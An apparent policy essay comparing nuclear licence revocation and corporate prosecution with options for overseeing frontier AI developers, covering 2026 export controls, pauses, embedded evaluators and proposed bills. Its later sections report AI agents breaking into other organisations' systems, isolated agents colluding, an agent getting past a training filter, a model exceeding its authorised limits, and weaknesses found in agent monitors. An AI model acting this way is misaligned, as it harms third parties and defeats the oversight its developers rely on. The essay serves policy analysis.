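Suppose, using invented figures, that clearing Marlow Bay's maintenance backlog would cost its operator $8 million. If the operator doesn't clear it, the regulator might suspend its permission to run the reactor, which would cost it $40 million, or revoke its licence, which would cost it $500 million. The operator thinks suspension is 25 per cent likely and revocation 1 per cent likely. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $10 million from suspension and $5 million from revocation.

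| Threat | Loss if carried out | Chance | Expected loss | Does the operator spend $8 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension alone | $40 million | 25% | $10 million | Yes |
| Revocation alone | $500 million | 1% | $5 million | No |
| Both | | | $15 million | Yes |

Revocation is more than twelve times as costly as suspension but half as effective. For it to work on its own, operators would need to think it was more than 1.6 per cent likely.

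A remote threat can still change a decision. If the operator thought suspension only 10 per cent likely, its expected loss would be $4 million and it would leave the backlog alone. A 1 per cent chance of revocation adds $5 million, and with an expected loss of $9 million the operator would clear the backlog. This illustrates the idea behind the pyramid, because the threat of revocation makes up for the weak threat of suspension below it.

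A company that could not survive revocation might fear a 1 per cent chance of it much more than the calculation suggests. The calculation also leaves out the managers who decide about the backlog, who don't bear the company's losses and may worry more about their own jobs.

Nobody knows how likely a real operator should think revocation is. The lack of any known case is little help, because few operators gave the NRC serious cause to revoke a licence, and none is known to have kept defying it until revocation was the only option left. The record would look the same if operators always complied before revocation became necessary or if the NRC would never have revoked a licence.

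The best evidence comes from times when a regulator came close to using a rare power. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy made an offer within hours of hearing about a draft shutdown order. The threat worked only in part, because the two sides settled on a shutdown date between the ones each wanted. No comparable episode shows an operator changing course because it feared revocation.

### Can a licence become too consequential to withdraw?

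If the public comes to rely heavily on an operator, the regulator may no longer be willing to withdraw its licence, and the operator may stop fearing that it will. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more people depend on what an operator produces, the more it costs the public to withdraw its licence.
2. Everyone can see that cost, but nobody can see the accident that withdrawal prevented.
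3. Operators know this.
4. So the threat of withdrawal weakens as dependence grows.

**Dependence on a plant makes revoking its licence more expensive.** Suppose the regulator believes that leaving Marlow Bay's licence in place carries a 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion accident, an expected cost of $200 million. If revocation would cost the public $50 million in replacement power and legal fees, the regulator would prefer to revoke. If the region had come to rely on the plant and revocation would cost $1 billion, the regulator would prefer not to, and its threat to revoke would no longer be credible.

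The public can often replace a company, or a plant's output, without losing much else. Governments can also reduce the harm in advance, as banking regulators do when they make large banks plan for their own closure. Revoking a licence would therefore harm the public mainly where there is no substitute and nobody has prepared one.

Revoking a licence can cause a blackout, whose victims can complain, while nobody can identify the people it saved from an accident. An accident elsewhere can make the danger visible, as Fukushima did for the German government, so the balance between these concerns seems to depend on recent events. That helps an operator whose safety is declining, because decline usually happens in the quiet years between accidents, when the public is thinking about its electricity bills.

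Many operators may not know that a sanction is almost never used. Ayres and Braithwaite describe research by Hawkins on British water pollution inspectors, who hinted at terrible consequences from prosecution when the actual fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite evidence that safety departments exaggerate the regulator's power so that their bosses will give them money and authority. An operator could therefore still fear losing its licence after any real prospect of losing it has gone.

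A reactor operator would be harder to bluff, because it has specialist lawyers and sees inspectors every day. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether such a bluff could last in the United States, where companies are quicker to sue. They also warned that an agency with great but unused powers can lose its reputation the first time it tries to use them, if it loses in court or politicians back down. Something similar happened to Canada's regulator in 2007, when Parliament authorised the restart of the NRU reactor over the regulator's objection.

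Public dependence on an operator makes revocation less likely, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the threat, because such an operator usually has more to lose. Suppose Marlow Bay's owner expanded the site until losing the licence would cost it $2 billion, and this halved the chance of revocation to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss would double to $10 million, which would be enough by itself to make the operator clear the backlog. Dependence weakens the threat only if the chance of revocation falls faster than the operator's potential loss grows. That is most likely where the operator doesn't need the profit, as with the state-owned company that ran NRU.

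Suspension may also remain credible when revocation isn't, since a region that couldn't permanently lose a plant might manage without it for some months. The operator is safest from both sanctions when the public can't tolerate even a short interruption. If this cut the chance of suspension to 10 per cent and of revocation to 0.5 per cent, with the original losses of $40 million and $500 million, the expected loss would be $6.5 million and the operator would leave the backlog in place.

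### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

American prosecutors faced this problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen, one of the country's five largest, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after concealing its true finances. On 14 March 2002, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, according to *Indicting Corporations Revisited*. The Cato Institute's *Has the Pendulum Swung Too Far* recounts that a jury found the firm guilty in June and that it had closed its American business by August. The Spokesman-Review reported that clients left and about 28,000 people lost their jobs.

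The conviction worked much like a revocation, because it left Andersen unable to audit public companies. It may not have been the only cause of the firm's collapse. *Is Andersen's Number Up*, published by Knowledge at Wharton while the firm was still trading, reported that experts already gave it a slim chance of survival because an auditor depends on its reputation. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had required almost no proof of guilty intent, but by then there was no firm left to benefit. A regulator that revoked a reactor licence by mistake could find it similarly hard to undo the damage, since the plant's staff would have left before an appeal succeeded.

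The public could manage without Andersen, because four other large firms could take over its clients. In 2005 one of those four, KPMG, admitted a fraud that had generated at least $11 billion in false tax losses, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*. A guilty verdict would have barred KPMG from working for public companies, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG Agrees to $456M Shelter Settlement*. Instead, prosecutors made a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge if KPMG paid $456 million and kept to its terms, and they later dropped it.

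KPMG confessed and survived, while Andersen closed even though its conviction was overturned on appeal. This is good evidence that the public's dependence on a firm affects how it is punished. Andersen's closure had left fewer large auditors, so a second closure would have harmed the public more. Tanina Rostain, a law professor who had studied the case, told the Los Angeles Times (2005) there was a sense that three such firms might be too few. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said in a statement published by the Department of Justice that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy".

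Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator might gain a great deal from one famous victory over a powerful company. Prosecutors got such a case with Arthur Andersen, which collapsed. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, defence lawyers cited the collapse for years to argue that the government should rarely charge companies. But KPMG, which had seen its rival disappear, admitted wrongdoing and paid a penalty without a trial. The Andersen case seems to have increased the loss that companies feared from prosecution while making prosecutors less likely to inflict it.

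Even when the public depends on a company, it can usually do without a particular manager, so authorities can still punish individuals. Sixteen former KPMG partners and two other people faced criminal charges after the case against the firm had ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. After Davis-Besse, the NRC banned five former employees but let the company keep its licence.

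### The companies that prosecutors spared

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, argues in his book *Too Big to Jail* that prosecutors compromise too much with companies. *Too Vast to Succeed*, Baer's review of the book, attributes this partly to fear of the side effects of a criminal charge. This concern began with banks whose failure might damage the economy, but Garrett says prosecutors have extended it to drug, health care, gas and manufacturing companies, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. Most agreements between prosecutors and companies involve a fine, ethics training for staff and a better compliance programme, usually described in vague terms such as "effective compliance", according to The New York Review of Books. Nuclear operators make similar promises in confirmatory action letters, but these are more specific and inspectors check them.

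Garrett called the agreements "plea agreements by another name, without the consequences of conviction" in the University of Virginia's *Law Professor’s Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations*. He wants more convictions, closer supervision by judges, and fines large enough to deter.

Prosecutors do convict many companies. Garrett's database lists 2,163 corporate convictions and guilty pleas since 2000, according to the University of Virginia. But major companies more often get an agreement with prosecutors, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Nuclear regulation is similarly split, since radiography companies have lost their licences but reactor operators have not.

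The fear behind the agreements may be exaggerated. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) tracks 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Thirty-six were still in business on the same stock exchange and under the same name. Eleven had merged with other companies or been bought on good terms. Four had failed, but none because of its conviction. Andersen isn't in the sample because it was a partnership. The results show that a conviction is not usually fatal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because prosecutors chose whom to convict and may have spared the companies they thought most likely to collapse.

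The survival of most convicted companies does not show that revoking an operating licence is safer than regulators think. Those companies survive because customers can go on buying their products, whereas an auditor convicted of a felony, as Arthur Andersen was, loses permission to do its main work. Markoff proposed that prosecutors should spare only companies whose core business a conviction would threaten. Revoking an operating licence always threatens the core business, because the licence is permission to do that work, so a reactor operator that lost its licence would be in Andersen's position.

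Markoff's result is more useful for judging lesser penalties, such as fines and criminal settlements. Prosecutors can credibly threaten these because imposing them doesn't cut off customers' electricity. But FirstEnergy's payments over Davis-Besse were small compared with the cost of the plant's shutdown, so the threat of such penalties may still not outweigh the savings from years of neglect.

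## What can governments do today about a frontier AI developer whose safety practice declines?

As of December 2026, no government appears to license companies to develop frontier AI, so governments can't respond to a decline in a developer's safety practice by revoking its licence. They can use other powers. The European Union can withdraw a model from its market, and China can keep a chatbot from launching. In June 2026 the United States used export law to make Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, switch off its two newest models worldwide. But when AI agents at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers that year, the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to restart it.

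We can test each power on an invented developer, Tarn. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write much of Tarn's code. Monitoring software raises an alarm when an agent does something it shouldn't. Two years ago staff checked every alarm within a day. Nobody has been harmed so far, but hundreds of alarms now wait for weeks, and a manager has told staff to close the older ones unread.

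### Europe, China and the American states

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest standing powers. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can then request that the provider correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also make a provider's own commitments binding, much as the NRC does with a confirmatory order. It can enforce these rules from August 2026.

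Tarn might be in breach of the Act before any accident, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a backlog of unread alarms is evidence that Tarn isn't doing so. But the Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market. Tarn could give up its European customers and go on training models in California.

China's system looks more like licensing. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. In practice this works as approval before launch, and officials can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The measures don't cover a company that develops AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company like Tarn in China could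 let its alarms pile up as long as it used its agents only internally.

In the United States, some states have acted before Congress. Between them, California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report serious incidents, register with the state or undergo audits. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. If Tarn had promised in its framework to check alarms promptly, California's attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Fines are the main sanction in both California and New York, and $1 million is a small sum for a company of Tarn's size.

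### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5, the company's most powerful model for cyber security work, and Fable 5, which offered much of the same ability to the public. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its customers were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

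Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, but officials had told the company about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a serious jailbreak, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

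Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and at once, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had also used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the use of this letter the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. One rule that Commerce cited applies to military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Letting a foreigner in the United States use a technology counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology to them. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Commerce could reply that a rival can train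 its own model on enough of those answers. But the same regulations exclude compiled software from this rule, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from it.

Rozenshtein thought the legal theory plausible on its face. He also pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would hardly have been needed if the law already covered such access.

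The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, apparently before any court had ruled. It had already let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign staff of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Commerce lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Customers began to regain access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

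Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other departments had reviewed the letter beforehand and that the law didn't require them to. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications. Kessler said another part of Commerce had assessed the risk. He expected more rules on model releases, but the current framework, a presidential order from June, is voluntary. Developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

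The government can therefore stop a commercial model within hours if it is willing to take some legal risk. But an export letter would be of little use against Tarn, because Commerce can use it to control which foreigners receive a model, while Tarn's American staff could still train models, run agents and ignore the alarms. The letter also gave other developers no standard to meet. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to treat similarly capable models the same way.

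### The break-ins and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

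Both companies then stopped some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber security tests, and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the exercises |
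| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause began after an agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

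The companies chose these measures, and each set its own conditions for resuming. OpenAI's condition in September was its confidence in its safeguards, which outsiders can't test. But after Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy couldn't restart its reactor until the NRC was satisfied.

The public learned more about the break-ins than about the pauses. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a test of OpenAI's monitoring, but nothing on whether either company had stopped the work it said it had stopped. Both may well have done so, since any employee could easily expose a false claim, but nobody outside the companies appears to have checked.

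A developer's financial commitments are a reason to want a check on its safety practice. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of which it can't cancel. A company with commitments that large loses a great deal of money every week its computers stand idle.

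### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Outside testers had usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. They also miss a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to alarms, so testing only Tarn's finished model would reveal nothing about the alarms there.

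Anthropic has largely kept its promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Earlier in the year the companies had much more control, and they approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

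METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system in which evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements, which rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company. Accenture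 is too large to depend on one client, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry closely, praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped this first phase would lead to something closer to the original promise.

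There is some evidence that testers with this kind of access find real weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March. In October, METR reported similar results from testing OpenAI's system with another research group, Redwood Research. A tester who spent three weeks inside Tarn would probably notice that alarms were going unread.

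Access also creates risks for the companies. In August METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR has similar access, but bank inspectors work for an agency that can punish the bank. METR can publish what it finds but can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic invited it in voluntarily.

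### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord began without dates, but officials and companies agreed some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to:

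- form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models;
- announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. These measures would be useful with a declining developer. An outside auditor might find Tarn's backlog and could report it to the board committee. But a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking any law.

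Federal agencies could still act under general laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of the AI companies. If Tarn advertised careful monitoring while its managers closed alarms without reading them, the commission might be able to charge it with deception. The Justice Department announced a task force on super intelligence in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's purpose as coordinating enforcement, preventing misuse of AI and supporting innovation. The task force is to advise on proposals that help AI "without burdensome regulation", which doesn't suggest a future licensing office.

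### Proposals for licences

Altman made the best-known proposal for licensing in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency that licenses AI work above a certain level of capability and "can take that license away".

Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some way to enforce them. They listed licences for training or releasing the riskiest models as one option, but warned that licensing the AI systems of the time could create burdens disproportionate to the risk.

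That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would need to test its models, manage their risks and report incidents. Their 2025 bill came close to requiring a licence, though it didn't use the word. It would have barred companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

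In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) considered whether the law should regulate AI models or the companies that build them. They preferred regulating companies, picked out by features such as how much they spend on AI research. Rules about models usually apply when a developer trains or releases a particular model, but a company can also create danger by securing its systems poorly or using its AI carelessly in its own work. Tarn's problem is in how the company operates, and every model it has released might still pass a test.

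The 2026 bills would mostly create a power to stop dangerous work without first requiring a licence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the first, third and fourth proposals in this table, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the second.

| Proposal | Who could stop the work | When |
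|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A model's development, release or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A model is foreseeably about to cause over $1 billion of damage, or to leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents |
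| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the Act itself | Advanced development pauses until a federal agency exists to protect the public |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with support from both parties. Its duties vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The emergency power covers internal use, whereas the export letter to Anthropic did not cover internal use by American staff.

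Anthropic's draft is narrower. It covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused damage near the bill's threshold, although a judge would also have to consider the risk of such damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

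The first three would not apply to Tarn. A catastrophe might be hidden among its alarms, but nobody could show that one was imminent, and the company has caused no incident. NRC staff faced a similar question about Davis-Besse in 2001. None of them expected an accident within weeks, and they let the reactor keep running. Audits under the FRONTIER Act would be more likely to expose the alarms, and officials could then press Tarn to deal with them.

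None of these bills is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models. But President Trump, a Republican who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", could veto a bill.

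### Objections to licensing

An old objection to licensing is that it protects companies that already have licences. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors, and a start-up can't, so a company like OpenAI might welcome a rule that keeps out competitors. Proposals since 2023 have partly addressed this by exempting small companies. The framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The objection still partly applies to a company about to meet these criteria, which would face all the duties at once.

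Others fear that officials would abuse the power, and the Fable episode supports their concern. The government acted through a private letter, on contested facts, against a company that the Pentagon had already banned, and the defence secretary celebrated the result. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Supporters of licensing can cite the same episode, because it showed that the government will stop a model even without a licensing law. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write proper standards if officials are going to use such a power. A court hearing, as in Anthropic's draft, would make abuse harder but would slow down an urgent decision.

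Licence conditions are hard to write because nobody yet knows what a developer must do to be safe. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any company at present, so a regulator that demanded it would halt every new model. This is a strong argument against a pass mark for models, but a weaker one against conditions on the company's conduct, since a regulator can require staff to read their alarms without any new science.

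The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, objected to the Fable controls partly because export controls depend on physical chokepoints, where inspectors can count goods by serial number, and software has none. This objection holds for a model whose weights anyone can download, because no order can call back the copies. It is weaker for models that run only on their developer's computers, since the developer can switch them off, as Anthropic did with Fable worldwide in an evening.

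Some objectors think any licence would slow American companies while foreign rivals carried on. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The export letter shows that a government that takes this view can still restrict a model when it sees a threat, but it then has to act after release, when customers already depend on the model.

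## Could a licence for a frontier AI developer be withdrawn in practice?

If a government licensed AI developers, it could probably withdraw a company's permission to train new models or to use them in its own work. Withdrawing the company's right to serve existing customers would be much harder. A developer that stops work leaves no hot fuel to look after, so the regulator wouldn't need to keep it on as a caretaker, as reactor regulators do with operators. But a large developer has customers all over the world, a decline in its safety is harder to prove than at a reactor, and its foreign rivals would keep working.

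### Customers and substitutes

A reactor supplies electricity to one region, while a large AI developer supplies companies in many countries, some of which build their own products on its models. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*. A company can depend on a model without its managers knowing. When the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, lawyers advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code systems for connections to the two models (National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

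The June suspension was only a mild test of that dependence, because Fable 5 had been public for only days and Anthropic's older models kept running. Suvrankar Datta, who leads a health AI group at Ashoka University in India, had planned to test Fable on medical questions. He told Mint, in *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, that his team was going back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. If a regulator had revoked Anthropic's whole licence, his team would have lost Opus 4.8 too. A software executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* said that "hundreds of millions" already used the technology, which may be true of AI chatbots in general but not of a model a few days old.

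Judged by the number of people affected, then, the developer's licence would be harder to withdraw than the reactor operator's.

Nuclear power and frontier AI are closer in how easily customers could switch. When Marlow Bay stops, grid operators call on other power stations and most customers notice nothing. AI customers have to change their own software and test whether the new model does the job, but many already do this. According to 24tv.ua, a study of 70,000 American companies' spending by the payments company Ramp found that Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools had stopped growing at 11 per cent. Companies were keeping the expensive model for their hardest tasks and giving routine work to cheaper ones, including older Anthropic models and open models from China.

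Computing power may be a tighter limit than software. If the largest developer closed, its rivals might not have enough spare chips to serve its customers. But the closed company's chips would fall idle at the same time, and their owners would want to rent them out, so the shortage might last weeks or months rather than years. For now, a single power reactor on a large grid is somewhat easier to replace than a leading developer. If one developer pulled so far ahead that no rival could do the same work, closing it would be as hard as closing Canada's isotope reactor.

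Closing an AI developer would also hurt people who never use its models. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the AI sector was becoming too big to fail (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*). He was concerned about the scale of the investment. Anthropic has been a listed company since November, so revoking its licence would also hurt shareholders.

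### What stays dangerous after a halt

The reactor's licence is harder to withdraw than an AI developer's in this respect, because Marlow Bay's fuel needs cooling for years whatever happens to the company, whereas a developer's models do nothing once the computers running them stop.

After a licence was withdrawn, somebody would still have to guard the model's weights for as long as they existed. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anthropic evidently thinks guarding weights is difficult, because it put off training its next model from November 2026 to at least January, partly to protect the weights better (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and can't undo it because the thief can make more copies. Hatz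 (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, notes that this danger has no direct nuclear parallel.

But weights, unlike plutonium, can be deleted. A regulator could therefore end most of a developer's remaining hazard in an afternoon if it could find every copy. It might hesitate, because deletion would destroy evidence and much of what creditors could recover. It would also have to act quickly, because security staff would soon leave a company with no future.

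Deleting a model doesn't remove what people have already learned from it. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. If a later model found a practical attack, people who had learned of it would still know it after the company closed.

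### Evidence of decline

The NRC has graded its findings on a public scale since 2000, but nobody grades AI developers in this way. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026) drew attention to this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* because it shows that a long report can still leave out what matters.

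Outsiders can't easily check a company's account of its own caution either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the run begin. The post does mention one check, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

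A regulator could already measure how long alarms wait, how many agents run without monitoring and how many security repairs are overdue. These are the equivalent of Marlow Bay's maintenance backlog. It would have trouble estimating how much danger each failure adds. Even for the cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse, where NRC staff had figures, outside experts found the risk estimate unreliable. Nobody has comparable figures for an unread alarm. A regulator could therefore show that Tarn was getting worse without being able to say how dangerous it had become, and Tarn's lawyers would use that to contest the withdrawal of its licence.

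The speed of model releases is another difficulty. The NRC expects real improvement at a Column 4 plant to take longer than several quarters. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a finding could concern a model that the company had already replaced. Findings about how the company's staff work would stay relevant for longer.

Employees may give the earliest warning, as whistleblowers did at Hamaoka. According to Ya Libnan, Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. A regulator couldn't revoke a licence on the basis of anonymous opinions, but they would be a good reason to send inspectors. On the evidence available today, a developer's licence would be harder to withdraw than a reactor operator's, because the regulator would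 have more trouble proving its case.

### Foreign rivals

Closing an American AI developer might help a Chinese one, whereas closing Marlow Bay would not help a power station in another country. Opponents of regulation often raise the risk of helping China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, said of a plan for testing models before release that "China's gonna win if we do this" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He expected models to queue for approval like drivers at a licensing office.

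This is a better argument against delaying every model than against closing one company. Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the best American developer is three months ahead of the second best and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the regulator closed the leader, the United States would still be six months ahead. The closed company's engineers would mostly find work at the remaining American companies, which might then speed up. The United States would lose more of its lead if the regulator closed two companies, or if the leader were far ahead of its American rivals.

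A politician under pressure may not work through this calculation. Sacks's argument is shorter than the reply to it, so concern about foreign competition would also make the developer's licence harder to withdraw.

### Separate permissions

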